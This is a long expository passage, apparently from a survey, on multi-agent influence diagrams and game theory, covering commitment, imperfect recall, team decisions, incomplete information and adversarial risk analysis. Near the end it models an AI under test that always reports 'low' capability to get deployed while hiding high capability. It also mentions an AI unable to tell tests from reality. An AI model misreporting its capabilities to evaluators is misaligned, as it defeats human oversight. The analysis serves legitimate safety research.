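Commitment also removes the harm in the card game. A player 1 who has looked openly could commit to naming the true colour slightly less than two thirds of the time. Player 2's best response would be to name the colour player 1 didn't, and player 1 would expect almost $4, the same as with the best blurred view. More generally, players who can commit publicly before anyone else chooses need not be harmed by their own information, because they can commit to ignoring it.

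In recent work, Liu and colleagues apply these ideas to teams of learning agents. They add a decision node whose output a single agent sees before acting, and train the node to steer the whole team towards one preferred equilibrium among several that achieve the main goal equally well. The other agents get no guidance and adapt to the one that does. The method worked in simulated particle environments and in the card game Hanabi.

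*Sequential Causal Normal Form Games* (Thumm, 2026) tests a different kind of knowledge, which is knowing how another player chose an action. In these games a leader can act on instinct, by deliberate choice, or by taking its own instinct into account, and the follower may or may not learn which. Across 100 small simulated games, total welfare was the same as in ordinary leader-follower play, and what the follower observed made no difference. Thumm attributes this to followers responding to the leader's action rather than how the leader chose it. That is reasonable when the action determines the follower's payoffs, as it does for Ben when Ana's hands are open. It would fail in the card game, where player 2 needs to know how player 1 chose a colour to judge whether the colour is right.

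### What these methods assume

Causal games need stronger assumptions than ordinary MAIDs. As in the fuel gauge example, observation alone may not show which way the causes run, so the modeller has to know this independently. Questions about what would have happened if a player had acted differently require even more. Hammond and colleagues point out that infinitely many deterministic mechanisms can produce the same randomised decision rule, and these can lead to different answers to such questions. Like ordinary MAIDs, causal games also assume that all players accept the same tables.

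Another difficulty is that a cycle among the rules can have several solutions, and the effect of a change may depend on which one the players had settled on. In the card game, suppose player 1 always names red without looking at the card. In a Nash equilibrium, player 2 can then plan to copy "black", since player 1 never says it. If player 1 now looks secretly and the card is black, naming black earns only $2, so looking lowers player 1's average payoff from $6 to $4. Requiring subgame perfection rules out this plan, but many games still have several equilibria.

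Hammond and colleagues respond by calculating an answer for every rational outcome, so the result is a set or a range. Mishra and colleagues' procedure picks one outcome at random and is intractable in general, though it may be practical for games with few players, few options and sparsely connected graphs.

Recording who has seen a change does not fully describe a secret either. In another example from Mishra and colleagues, two prisoners each serve one year if both cooperate and two years if both defect. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves five. Someone tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Mishra and colleagues assume that Alice now sees two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and that she cooperates half the time. Bob defects, so the expected total sentence rises from 4 years to 4.5.

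Their own procedure seems to give a different answer. It first fixes Bob's plan to defect and then lets Alice respond, and her best response is also to defect. This order suits the secret look at the card, because player 1 knows that player 2 hasn't noticed. But Alice cooperates only if she thinks Bob has heard the same news, and the model does not represent her beliefs about Bob's information.

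## What if a decision maker forgets, or a team cannot share what it knows?

The wildcatter has perfect recall because, when they decide whether to drill, they remember whether they bought the seismic test and what it showed. In general, a player has perfect recall in a diagram if their decisions can be ordered D₁, D₂, …, Dₘ so that each decision and all its parents are also parents of every later decision. Otherwise, the player has imperfect recall.

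Kuhn's theorem relies on perfect recall, and so do the early algorithms, which work backwards from the last decision. Without it, a player who cannot gain by changing one decision rule might still gain by changing two at once, and a game may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies.

### Taking the arcs literally

Lauritzen and Nilsson dropped the no-forgetting convention in *Representing and Solving Decision Problems with Limited Information* (2001). In their limited-memory influence diagram, the parents of a decision are exactly the variables that the decision maker knows and takes into account when making it. If no arc runs from an earlier observation to a decision, the decision maker has forgotten that observation by then.

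Their example is a breeder who keeps a pig for four months and then sells it, for 1,000 Danish kroner if it is healthy and 300 if it has a certain disease. In each of the first three months, a vet tests the pig and can treat it with an injection for 100 kroner. The pig starts out ill with probability 0.1. In the month after each test, a healthy pig falls ill with probability 0.2, or 0.1 if treated, and an ill pig stays ill with probability 0.9, or 0.5 if treated. The test is positive for 80% of ill pigs and 10% of healthy ones.

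A breeder who keeps full records has 2 decision contexts in the first month, 8 in the second and 32 in the third. If decisions continued monthly for a year, the twelfth alone would have 2²³ contexts, more than eight million. A breeder without records knows only the current test result, so has 2 contexts every month.

Lauritzen and Nilsson solve the version without records by single policy updating, where "policy" means the rule for one decision.

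1. Start with rules that choose every option with equal probability.
2. Pick one decision, hold all the other rules fixed, and find the best option in each of its contexts. Replace its rule with this one.
3. Do the same for the other decisions in turn, and repeat the round until it brings no further gain.

The random starting rules earn 644 kroner on average. In the third month, an injection costs 100 kroner and is worth 280 for an ill pig and 70 for a healthy one, so it pays only if the probability of illness is above 1/7. Under the starting rules, this probability is 0.74 after a positive test and 0.07 after a negative one. Treating only after a positive test therefore raises the average to 667. Using the same rule in the second month raises it to 690, and never treating in the first month raises it to 727, after which another round of updates doesn't change the rules.

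This breeder has only 64 policies without randomisation, and Lauritzen and Nilsson confirmed that none beats 727 kroner. Full records would raise the average to 729, so they are worth about 2 kroner per pig. The best plan with records is to treat in the second month if both tests so far were positive, and in the third month if that month's or the previous month's test was positive. The article prints a different rule for the third month, in which the breeder treats a pig whose latest test is negative only if both earlier tests were positive. That plan earns 726, less than the 727 possible without records.

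### When one rule at a time is enough

Single policy updating always stops at a local optimum, a policy that no change to a single decision rule can improve. If the diagram is soluble, meaning that its relevance graph has no cycle, this policy is also the best overall. We can then settle the decisions one at a time, as in the Tree Killer game, and updating them in that order finds the best policy in one round.

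*Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (2013) proves that every ordinary influence diagram with all its no-forgetting arcs is soluble. The diagram for the breeder without records is not soluble. Because the breeder has forgotten the results from earlier months, the best rule for the third month depends on how likely the pig is to be ill, which depends on the rules used in those months. The best rules for the earlier months in turn depend on what the breeder will do later.

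For larger problems that are not soluble, adding arcs that give the decision maker more information can set an upper limit on what the best policy could earn. If the breeder also knew last month's test result, last month's treatment and whether the pig was really ill then, the diagram would be soluble and the best policy would earn 732 kroner. Extra information cannot hurt a single decision maker, so no policy for the original problem can earn more than 732 kroner, and the policy that earns 727 kroner is within 5 kroner of the best.

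The gap can be much larger. Nilsson and Höhle (2005) studied a robot that starts at a random place in a maze and has ten moves to reach a goal, in *Methods for evaluating Decision Problems with Limited Information*. The robot senses only the walls around it and remembers nothing. They ran single policy updating 500 times for each of 12 combinations of maze, sensors and steering, choosing the order of updates at random. In one maze, with perfect sensors and steering, the worst run produced a policy that reached the goal 45.5% of the time, although another policy always reached it.

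The order of updates affected the average success rate across the 12 cases, which was 0.897 when updating from the last move to the first, 0.876 in random order, and 0.859 when always updating the rule that brought the largest immediate gain. The best method, simulated annealing, reached 0.906. It keeps some probability on inferior moves in the first few rounds, which helps it escape poor local optima. Taking the best of the 500 random runs in each case gave a similar average of 0.914.

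### Finding the best policy for certain

Mauá, De Campos and Zaffalon (2011), in *Solving Limited Memory Influence Diagrams*, give an algorithm that always finds the best policy. It builds partial solutions and discards any that another dominates. They tested it on random diagrams with up to 150 variables and 10⁶⁴ policies. They also proved that finding the best policy is NP-hard even if every variable has few values and the graph has small treewidth, a measure of how far it is from being a tree. In these cases, an algorithm can still get as close to the optimum as the user likes, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required.

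Another approach is to turn the diagram into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. *An efficient mixed-integer linear programming formulation for solving influence diagrams* (Terho, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing version called Decision Programming. It has a variable for each option in each decision context, set to 1 if the policy chooses that option and 0 otherwise. It also has a variable for each complete path of events and decisions, which can be positive only if the policy chooses every decision on the path. The program maximises the sum of probability times utility over the paths the policy allows. For the breeder without records, it has 12 option variables and 1,024 path variables.

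The number of paths doubles with every new two-valued variable. Another formulation, which groups the variables into a tree of small clusters, works well for problems that repeat the same pattern every period, like the breeder's. Terho and colleagues designed their formulation for problems that lack such a pattern and have few decisions and variables with many possible values. They found it much faster on those problems than both earlier formulations. All three can include a budget limit or a limit on the risk of bad outcomes.

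The choice of software matters when modeling a decision maker who forgets. According to Terho and colleagues, the program GeNIe assumes perfect recall by default, while Hugin uses single policy updating by default, which can stop at a local optimum.

### A team as one forgetful person

Members of a team may want the same outcome but be unable to tell each other everything they know. *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, by Apiruk Detwarasiti and Ross Shachter (2005), proposes treating such a team as one rational person with imperfect recall. This requires the members to agree on their beliefs and preferences. When this person makes the second member's decision, they have forgotten what they saw and did as the first member.

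Suppose two doctors, Clara and David, must each decide whether to stay at a hospital overnight. Each is rested or tired with equal probability and knows only their own state. The team gains 10 if at least one doctor stays. It loses 2 for each rested doctor who stays and 6 for each tired doctor who stays.

If the doctors could talk, a rested one would stay whenever possible. Somebody would always stay, at an average cost of 3, so the team would expect 10 − 3 = 7. Without talking, their best plan is for Clara always to stay and David always to go home, which gives 10 − 4 = 6. If David learns whether Clara is tired, she can stay when she is rested and he can stay when she isn't, which also gives 7, so this one-way message is worth up to 1 to the team. In the diagram, the message is an arc from Clara's state to David's decision.

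Single policy updating does not find the best plan here. It starts with each doctor staying at random half the time. David's presence then raises the chance of cover by one half, which is worth 5, so he should stay if rested and go home if tired. Clara's best reply to this rule is the same rule. The team now has cover three quarters of the time and expects 7.5 − 2 = 5.5. Neither doctor can improve on this by changing only their own rule. If Clara always stayed, the team would expect 5, and if she never did, it would expect 4.

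The doctors can get from 5.5 to 6 only by changing both rules together. Detwarasiti and Shachter's concept of a stable policy combines optimality with the idea of an equilibrium, and they extend it from single decisions to sets of decisions. The plan worth 5.5 is stable against changes by one doctor but not against changes by both at once.

### Forgetting a choice, and forgetting having chosen

A person can forget what they chose, or forget whether they have chosen at all. The standard game-theory example of the second kind is Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver, who is on a motorway with two exits. Leaving at the first exit gives the driver a payoff of 0, leaving at the second gives 4, and missing both gives 1. At each exit, the driver cannot tell whether it is the first or the second.

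The driver must therefore use the same rule at both junctions. Suppose the driver continues with probability q. The second exit then has probability q(1 − q) and missing both has probability q², so the expected payoff is

4q(1 − q) + q² = 4q − 3q²

The average payoff is highest at q = 2/3, where it is 4/3. Always leaving gives 0 and always continuing gives 1. If the driver chose between these two plans by tossing a coin once before setting out, the average would be at most 1.

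A driver who can count the junctions but forgets earlier choices would do much better, because they can plan to continue at the first junction and leave at the second, for a payoff of 4. Yet the ordinary diagram is the same for both drivers, with two decision nodes, no arc between them, and a payoff that depends on both decisions.

*On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* uses the rule nodes of a mechanised diagram to distinguish forgetfulness from absent-mindedness. A forgetful player has a separate rule node for each decision. An absent-minded player has one rule node with arrows into several decisions, and each arrow represents an independent draw from the same rule. Two decisions can share a rule only if they have the same options and the same possible contexts. This can't happen under perfect recall, because a later decision always has more parents than an earlier one.

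The two kinds of forgetting also differ in whether randomising can help. If a player is not absent-minded and the other players' policies are fixed, the player's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities they give the options in any one context. They can therefore put all the probability on the best option there, do the same in each other context in turn, and lose nothing. For the absent-minded driver, the same probability applies twice, so the payoff is curved and can be highest somewhere between never continuing and always continuing. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with three junctions, where the driver gets 6 for continuing twice and then leaving, and nothing otherwise. Any plan without randomisation earns 0, while continuing with probability 2/3 earns 8/9 on average.

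A player can be absent-minded in this technical sense without having a poor memory. For example, a player is absent-minded if they use one fixed rule, based only on the current state of play, in every round of a long game. An AI system in a safety test is also absent-minded if it cannot tell whether it is acting in a simulation or the real world and does not remember whether it has acted before.

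### A game with no equilibrium

Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Bob wins $1 from Alice if their choices differ and pays her $1 if they match. He must submit his choice the day before the game and confirm it on the day of the game. If his confirmation differs from his submission, he forfeits and pays $1. On the day of the game, he has forgotten what he submitted.

Let p be the probability that Bob submits heads and q the probability that he confirms heads. Alice cannot play one side for certain in an equilibrium, because Bob would choose the other side both times and she would then want to switch. She must therefore be indifferent, which requires Bob to end up with heads as often as with tails:

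pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), so p + q = 1

The probability that Bob contradicts himself is then p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. He breaks even on average when he doesn't contradict himself, so he loses at least $0.50 per game on average. But he could submit and confirm whichever side Alice plays less often, or either side if she plays them equally, and lose nothing on average. He would therefore switch, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies.

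Tewolde and colleagues give a similar example of a footballer taking a penalty, who picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick. The absent-minded version of Alice and Bob's game, in which Bob cannot remember whether he has already turned over a coin, has no such equilibrium either.

A player has sufficient recall if their own decisions do not rely on one another in a circle. If every player has it, the game is guaranteed an equilibrium in behavioural policies. Bob does not, because his best rule for submitting depends on his rule for confirming, and vice versa. If no decisions in the whole game rely on one another in a circle, the diagram has sufficient information, and the game has an equilibrium without randomisation. The Tree Killer game has sufficient information, although Bob cannot see the poison and Alice cannot see whether the tree is sick.

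Every diagram has a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies. At equilibrium in the game with the forgetful Bob, he tosses a fair coin beforehand to choose either heads both times or tails both times, and Alice plays each side half the time. Each has an expected payoff of 0. To represent Bob's toss, the modeller adds a decision node whose value is his whole plan, with an arc to each of his two decisions.

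These arcs mean that Bob remembers the plan on the day, even though he cannot remember his submitted choice. Tewolde and colleagues exclude mixed policies for this reason. The assumption is more plausible for a team, whose members can agree on a plan before they separate. A mixed policy may also need exponentially more numbers to write down than a behavioural one.

### Recommendations from a mediator

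A mixed policy coordinates the decisions of one player. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator coordinates several players by drawing a deterministic policy for each of them from a joint distribution that everyone knows, then telling each player only their own policy. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from the recommendation. In the diagram, the mediator's draw is a chance node, and helper nodes pass each player their own part and hide the rest. With private recommendations, players can sometimes do better than if the mediator announced the whole draw publicly, which would limit them to averages of Nash equilibrium payoffs.

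In another hiring game from *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, a worker is hard-working or lazy with equal probability and sends the company one of two signals. If the company hires a hard-working worker, the worker gets 4 and the company gets 10. If it hires a lazy one, the worker gets 6 and the company gets 0. If it doesn't hire, the worker gets 0 and the company gets 6. Since both signals are free, a lazy worker can copy a hard-working one's signal. In every correlated equilibrium, the company doesn't hire.

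The paper therefore defines a second kind, a MAID correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator gives each recommendation only when the player reaches the decision it applies to. A player who disobeys gets no further recommendations. In the hiring example, the mediator picks one of the two signals at random and reveals it only to a hard-working worker. The company hires if the worker sends that signal. A lazy worker has to guess and is right half the time.

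Two thirds of the workers who send it are hard-working, so hiring them earns the company 20/3 on average, more than the 6 it gets from rejecting them. The company rejects the others, who are all lazy. The worker expects 0.5 × 4 + 0.25 × 6 = 3.5 and the company expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 6.5, so both gain from the mediator. But the mediator must give lazy and hard-working workers different messages, even though the company cannot tell them apart. A mediator who relied on workers to describe themselves could not do this.

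Every Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is also a correlated equilibrium of both kinds, so every diagram has at least one of each.

### How hard are these diagrams to solve?

The same paper classifies the main computational questions about diagrams with behavioural policies. It assumes each node has few enough parents to keep the tables reasonably small.

| Question | In general | In special cases |
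|---|---|---|
| Can a player earn more than a given amount against the others' fixed policies? | NPᴾᴾ-complete | NP-complete with bounded treewidth; PP-complete if the player has a bounded number of decisions with a bounded number of parents |
| Is a given policy profile a Nash equilibrium? | coNPᴾᴾ-complete | coNP-complete with bounded treewidth; still coNPᴾᴾ-hard with sufficient information; still coNP-hard without chance nodes |
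| Does a Nash equilibrium exist? | NEXPTIME-hard | NEXPTIME-complete without chance nodes; always yes with sufficient recall |

A yes-or-no question is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is "yes", and in coNP if it can quickly check one that the answer is "no". PP covers questions about whether a probability is above a threshold, and calculations in a Bayesian network amount to such questions. In NPᴾᴾ, the checker can also get instant answers to PP questions. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proof may take exponential time. A problem is "hard" for a class if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, and "complete" if it is also in the class.

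Finding a Nash equilibrium in mixed policies is PPAD-hard, even for games written as a payoff table, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. But a program can find an equilibrium without randomisation in polynomial time if the diagram has sufficient information, its decisions have few parents, and the first question in the table is easy for it. It can also find a MAID correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if the diagram has sufficient recall and bounded treewidth. Nobody knows whether this is possible for ordinary correlated equilibria.

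These classes measure difficulty relative to the size of the diagram, which can be exponentially smaller than the game tree. Tewolde and colleagues proved that, for games given as trees, deciding whether an approximate equilibrium in behavioural strategies exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Σ₂ᴾ lies above NP but inside NEXPTIME.

### Faster methods for forgetful players and teams

In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) convert a game between two opposing teams into an equivalent "belief game" between two players with perfect recall. Each player is a coordinator who doesn't know the team members' private information and gives them instructions that cover everything a member might know. For the two doctors, the coordinator would choose one of four instructions for Clara, such as "stay if rested", and then one of four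 for David. The coordinator remembers all earlier instructions, so standard methods for games with perfect recall apply.

The drawback of the belief game is its size, which can be exponentially larger than the original's. It is at most of order bᵈᵏ, where b is the largest number of options at any point, d is the length of the game, and k measures how much information a player can forget or a team's members cannot share. Carminati and colleagues avoid building the belief game by merging equivalent situations in a directed acyclic graph, whose size is at most of order |H|(b + 1)ᵏ⁺¹, where |H| is the number of points in the original tree. With two options, ten moves and k = 3, the first formula gives about a billion, and the second gives about 166,000 if the tree has 2,047 points.

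In experiments, this made solving benchmark team games much faster when k was low. The method requires all players to know how many moves have taken place, so it excludes absent-mindedness.

In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study single decision makers, including absent-minded ones. They look for strategies that the decision maker cannot improve by deviating just once, at one kind of situation, and otherwise keeping to the strategy. For the driver who continues with probability q, a single deviation to continuing is worth 4 − 3q at the first junction and 1 at the second. The driver reaches the second junction with probability q, so the total is 4 − 2q. Leaving is worth 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second, for a total of 4q. The totals are equal at q = 2/3, which is also the best strategy.

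Their preferred method, regret matching, keeps a running total of how much better each option would have been than the current mixture. It then chooses among the options with positive totals, with probabilities proportional to those totals. If the driver starts at q = 0.5, the values of q in the next five rounds are 1, 0.25, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.67.

On 61 test problems, regret matching usually converged many orders of magnitude faster than gradient descent, the standard method, which takes small steps in the direction of steepest improvement. Regret matching's strategies were also at least as good and often better. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best strategy when it finishes, converged only on tiny problems. Regret matching gives no such guarantee. For example, the doctors' plan worth 5.5 passes its test because neither doctor can improve on it alone.

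## What if the players disagree about which game they are in?

In all the diagrams so far, even those with forgetful players, everyone accepts the same graph, tables and payoffs, and players differ only in what they have observed. Real opponents often know less. Two firms that compete on price may not know each other's costs, and each may be unsure how much the other knows about its own costs.

Such games have incomplete information, meaning that some players are unsure of the payoffs, the options or what the others know. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, blamed the slow progress of the theory on an infinite regress. For example, the price that firm 1 sets depends on what it believes about firm 2's costs, on what it believes firm 2 believes about firm 1's costs, and so on without end. If beliefs are probability distributions, a belief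 about another player's belief is a distribution over distributions.

### Turning the other player into a chance node

Harsanyi avoided the regress by putting everything a player knows privately into one variable, the player's type. A type can include the player's payoffs and beliefs about the others. The game begins with a lottery that draws a type for each player from a joint distribution. Each player sees only their own type, but they all know the distribution. The result is an ordinary game with hidden chance moves.

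In a MAID, each type is a chance node with arcs into that player's decisions and into the payoffs it affects. The worker's temperament in the hiring game is an example. Suppose each of the two firms has either low or high costs, with these joint probabilities.

| | Firm 2 low | Firm 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Firm 1 high | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If firm 1 has low costs, it believes that firm 2 has low costs with probability 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. If firm 1 has high costs, this probability is 0.4. Firm 2 gives probability 2/3 to firm 1 having low costs if its own costs are low, and 1/4 if they are high. The table also determines the firms' beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any depth, without further numbers. For example, a low-cost firm 1 thinks there is a 0.8 chance that firm 2 gives probability 2/3 to firm 1 having low costs, and a 0.2 chance that firm 2 gives it probability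 1/4.

The joint table is a common prior, a single distribution that all the players know and that each updates by Bayes' rule to get their own beliefs. *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013) points out that this implies people's beliefs differ only because they have observed different things.

Suppose that a low-cost firm 2 gives probability 1/2, instead of 2/3, to firm 1 having low costs, and the other three beliefs stay the same. Each belief is fine on its own, but no joint table produces all four. A table for two firms with two types has only three free numbers, so three of the beliefs determine the fourth. Beliefs formed independently would almost never fit a joint table. Foxabbott and colleagues quote a textbook's remark that the consistent cases are "a set of measure zero" among all possible ones.

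An ordinary MAID can represent Harsanyi's types only under a common prior, because every belief in it comes from the same tables. It can sometimes reproduce the behaviour of players without a common prior if we change their payoffs, a result of Roger Myerson's that Gal and Pfeffer (2008) describe in *Networks of Influence Diagrams*. Suppose a player thinks a coin lands heads with probability 0.8, but the diagram's table has 0.5. If we multiply the player's payoffs after heads by 1.6 and after tails by 0.4, each option has the same expected utility in the diagram as it has under the player's own beliefs. The diagram then gives the player's actual choices, but anyone reading it would mistake a disagreement about the coin for a difference in tastes.

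In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi extended the theory to games with no common prior, but advised analysts to use a common prior unless they had a special reason not to. One such reason is that a player is wrong about the game.

### A network of mental models

Gal and Pfeffer represent players' different views of a game by linking several MAIDs in a network. Each MAID, called a block, is a mental model that someone might use to make a decision. A block can contain a "Mod node", a chance node whose values are blocks. Bob's Mod node for Alice's decision gives the probability, in his view, that she uses each block to make that decision.

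In their baseball example, Alice, whose team is batting, decides whether her runner should try to steal a base. Bob can call a pitch-out, a defensive throw that makes it easier to catch the runner but is wasted if the runner stays put. A slow runner who tries to steal is out with probability 0.8 after a pitch-out and 0.6 otherwise. For a fast runner, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.2. Bob believes the runner is slow, but gives probability 0.8 to Alice thinking the runner is fast. The network has a top-level block with a slow runner and another block with a fast one. Bob's Mod node gives probability 0.2 to Alice using the top-level block and 0.8 to her using the other.

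Suppose Alice's team is leading. In the block with the fast runner, stealing is worth 42 to Alice if Bob calls a pitch-out and 72 if he doesn't, while staying put is worth 10 if he calls it and 0 if he doesn't, so she steals. Bob's payoffs are the negative of hers. When a slow runner steals, a pitch-out gives him 26 on average and doing nothing gives him 4. He expects a steal at least 80% of the time, so he should call the pitch-out. But Alice in the top-level block knows that the runner is slow and stays put, leaving Bob with a payoff of −10. Gal and Pfeffer report that Bob doesn't call the pitch-out, which does not follow from their published payoffs.

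Solving a network involves converting it into one large MAID and finding that MAID's Nash equilibrium. The conversion gives each player a separate copy of every variable downstream of a decision, and adds chance nodes that pick the right block's decision rule according to the Mod nodes. The resulting MAID is at most the size of a block times the number of blocks times the number of players. Its Nash equilibria are correct, but the diagram doesn't show that Alice's copy and Bob's copy of a variable are beliefs about the same event.

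Foxabbott and colleagues write that these networks assume a common prior over types, but the baseball example contradicts this. The Alice who thinks the runner is fast is certain that Bob agrees with her, so a common prior would have to give probability zero to Bob thinking "slow" while Alice thinks "fast". Bob gives that combination probability 0.8. Gal and Pfeffer do assume that a single equilibrium covers the whole network. The managers can disagree about the runner but not about what someone using a given block will do, as if they had all solved the same network in the same way.

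Players in a network can also doubt their own later decisions. A company's Mod node for one of its later decisions might assign some probability to a block in which advertising has made the company too optimistic about sales. The solution then contains two rules for that decision, the best one and the one the company will actually follow, so the company can consider the mistake it might make later when it decides whether to advertise.

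Gal and Pfeffer tested the approach on rock-paper-scissors, using a program that predicts an opponent's next move from past ones. Suppose it predicts that Alice will play rock. If Bob believes this, he plays paper. If Alice expects that, she plays scissors. If Bob expects that, he plays rock, and if Alice thinks one step further, she plays paper. Their program learned during play how many steps ahead its opponent was thinking. It played ten matches of 3,000 rounds against each of the ten best entrants to a programming competition and beat them all, whereas equilibrium play would only have broken even. But the opponents were handicapped. They could use only the last 100 rounds, though Gal and Pfeffer's network used only the last four, and the competition's winner, Iocaine Powder, played without its usual tactic of switching to equilibrium play when it was losing.

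### Models nested to a fixed depth

Interactive influence diagrams, which Prashant Doshi, Yifeng Zeng and colleagues developed in the 2000s, represent a game from one player's point of view and stop the regress at a chosen depth. At level 0, the diagram is an ordinary influence diagram in which the other player's move is a chance node with a fixed table. At level 1 and above, it contains a model node, whose values are candidate diagrams for the other player, each one level lower. The solver finds the best move in each candidate and combines these moves, weighted by the candidates' probabilities, into the table for the other player's move.

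In Ana and Ben's coin game with closed hands, Ana at level 0 treats Ben's guess as a coin toss. Her left hand would cost her $0.50 on average and her right hand $1.50, so she uses the left. At level 1, Ben expects this and guesses left. At level 2, Ana expects that and uses her right hand, and at level 3 Ben guesses right. If Ben is unsure whether Ana is at level 0 or level 2, he should guess right once the probability of level 2 exceeds 1/4, because a correct "right" pays three times as much as a correct "left".

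This gives Ben a definite choice, whereas in equilibrium he would only randomise. But his choice depends entirely on his estimate of Ana's level, and the choices repeat in a cycle as the level rises, so raising his estimate by one level can reverse his choice.

In the version for repeated decisions, a solver has to update each candidate model of the other player for every move that player might have made and everything they might have seen. With two possible moves and two possible observations per round, ten candidates can become 10 × 4⁵ = 10,240 after five rounds. Solvers keep the number down by merging candidates that predict the same behaviour.

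### Solving the game for one side

Adversarial risk analysis, which David Ríos Insua, Jesús Ríos and David Banks proposed in 2009, is also a method for advising a single player. Like the first version of Vonk and colleagues' cyber attack model, it treats the opponent's decision as a chance node. It adds a way to fill in that node's probability table by analysing the opponent's decision problem. For a defender facing an attacker, the steps are as follows.

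1. Draw the defender's problem as an influence diagram, with the attacker's decision as a chance node.
2. Draw the attacker's problem as the defender imagines it, with the defender's decision as a chance node.
3. Put probability distributions on everything in the attacker's problem that the defender doesn't know, such as the attacker's payoffs and beliefs.
4. Draw values from these distributions at random, find the attacker's best choice, and repeat many times. The share of draws in which the attacker chooses an option is its probability in the defender's diagram.
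5. Pick the defence with the highest expected utility.

Suppose a successful attack costs the defender 100. An attack succeeds with probability 0.6 if the site is unprotected and 0.2 if it is protected. Protection costs the defender 28, and an attack costs the attacker 12. The defender doesn't know how much the attacker values success and treats every amount from 0 to 100 as equally likely. The attacker cannot see whether the site is protected. The defender doesn't know what probability the attacker gives to protection and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely.

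The attacker then attacks in 67% of draws. The defender's expected loss is 0.67 × 60 = 40.2 if the site is unprotected and 28 + 0.67 × 20 = 41.4 if it is protected, so the advice is to leave it unprotected.

To find an equilibrium, we have to assume instead that both sides know all the costs and probabilities, and that the attacker's value for success is drawn from a distribution known to both. The defender then protects the site half the time, and the attacker attacks if success is worth more than 30 to them, which happens 70% of the time. The defender loses 42 on average whether or not it protects the site.

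Someone who favors equilibrium analysis would object that the advice fails if the attacker can work it out. An attacker who knows that the site is unprotected attacks whenever success is worth more than 20, which happens 80% of the time. The defender then loses 48, but would have lost only 44 with protection. Harsanyi made the general objection in 1982, in reply to Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey. They had argued that a player needs only subjective probabilities for what the opponents will do, and he answered that these probabilities should follow from the fact that the opponents are rational too. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* describes the relation between game theory's solutions and subjective probability as controversial.

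Supporters of adversarial risk analysis reply that real attackers cannot repeat the calculation because they do not know the defender's estimates, and that equilibrium analysis assumes shared knowledge that enemies rarely have. A defender who suspects that the attacker can repeat the calculation can include that possibility in step 3. In the example, deciding by coin toss whether to protect the site would cost 0.6 more than the recommended plan if the 67% estimate is right, and 2 less if the attacker has guessed the plan. The choice therefore depends on how much the defender trusts the estimate.

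The two methods agree if the attacker sees the defence before choosing. The attacker then does not need to predict the defender's choice, and both calculations use the defender's distribution over the attacker's payoffs in the same way.

### Diagrams that contain beliefs about diagrams

Foxabbott and colleagues keep all the players in the model and drop the common prior. In their example, a human tests an AI system and then decides whether to deploy it. The system's capability is high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The AI knows which, and reports "low" or "high". The human is testing whether the report is honest, but the AI believes the human is testing for dangerous capabilities.

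| | The real game | The game the AI believes in |
|---|---|---|
| What the human sees | Capability and report | Report only |
| Human's payoff for deploying | 1 if the report is true, −5 if false | 1 if capability is low, −5 if high |
| Human's payoff for not deploying | 0 | 0 |
| AI's payoff | 1 if deployed, −1 if not | 1 if deployed, −1 if not |

In the real game, the human should deploy the system only if the report is true, so the AI would do best to be honest. In one equilibrium of the game the AI believes in, the AI always reports "low" and the human deploys after "low" but not after "high". The report then carries no information, and deploying is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the human. If each side follows the equilibrium of its own game, the AI hides its high capability and the human, who can see the capability, refuses to deploy. These two strategies together are not an equilibrium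 of either game.

An incomplete-information MAID represents the whole situation. It consists of the players, a set of subjective MAIDs, and one member of that set that is the true situation. A subjective MAID is a MAID together with a probability distribution for each player over the whole set. The definition is circular on purpose, since following the distributions from one subjective MAID to the next gives each player's beliefs about beliefs to any depth. The example needs only two:

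- **S_H** contains the real game. In it, the human is certain of S_H and the AI is certain of S_A.
- **S_A** contains the game the AI believes in. In it, both are certain of S_A.

The true situation is S_H. The human knows that the AI is mistaken, and the AI thinks that everybody agrees with it.

The distributions must satisfy a coherence condition, which requires players to know their own beliefs. If P_i(S′ | S) is the probability that player i gives to S′ in situation S, then in every S the player must give probability 1 to situations where they hold the same beliefs as in S. The AI meets this condition because it is certain of S_A in both situations. It would fail the condition if it had doubts in S_A, because it would then be certain of a situation in which it was uncertain.

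Coherence concerns one player at a time and does not make the players' beliefs fit together. A common prior p would also have to satisfy

p(S′) = Σ_S P_i(S′ | S) × p(S)

for every player i and every S′. Apply this to the AI with S′ = S_H. The AI gives S_H probability 0 in both situations, so p(S_H) = 0. The equation does have a solution, with all the probability on S_A, but that prior makes the true situation impossible, so no updating from it could make the human certain of S_H.

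The players in this example have no common prior because the AI gives the honesty test zero probability. If it gave that test even a 1% chance, a prior of 0.01 for S_H and 0.99 for S_A would fit both players, provided the human still knew which test was running. An ordinary MAID could then represent the situation with a chance node for the kind of test, which only the human sees, and a helper node that shows the human the capability only in the honesty test. The AI would still always report "low" in the corresponding equilibrium. Giving every possibility a positive probability doesn't guarantee a common prior, though, since the two firms did so and still had none.

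### Equilibrium without agreement

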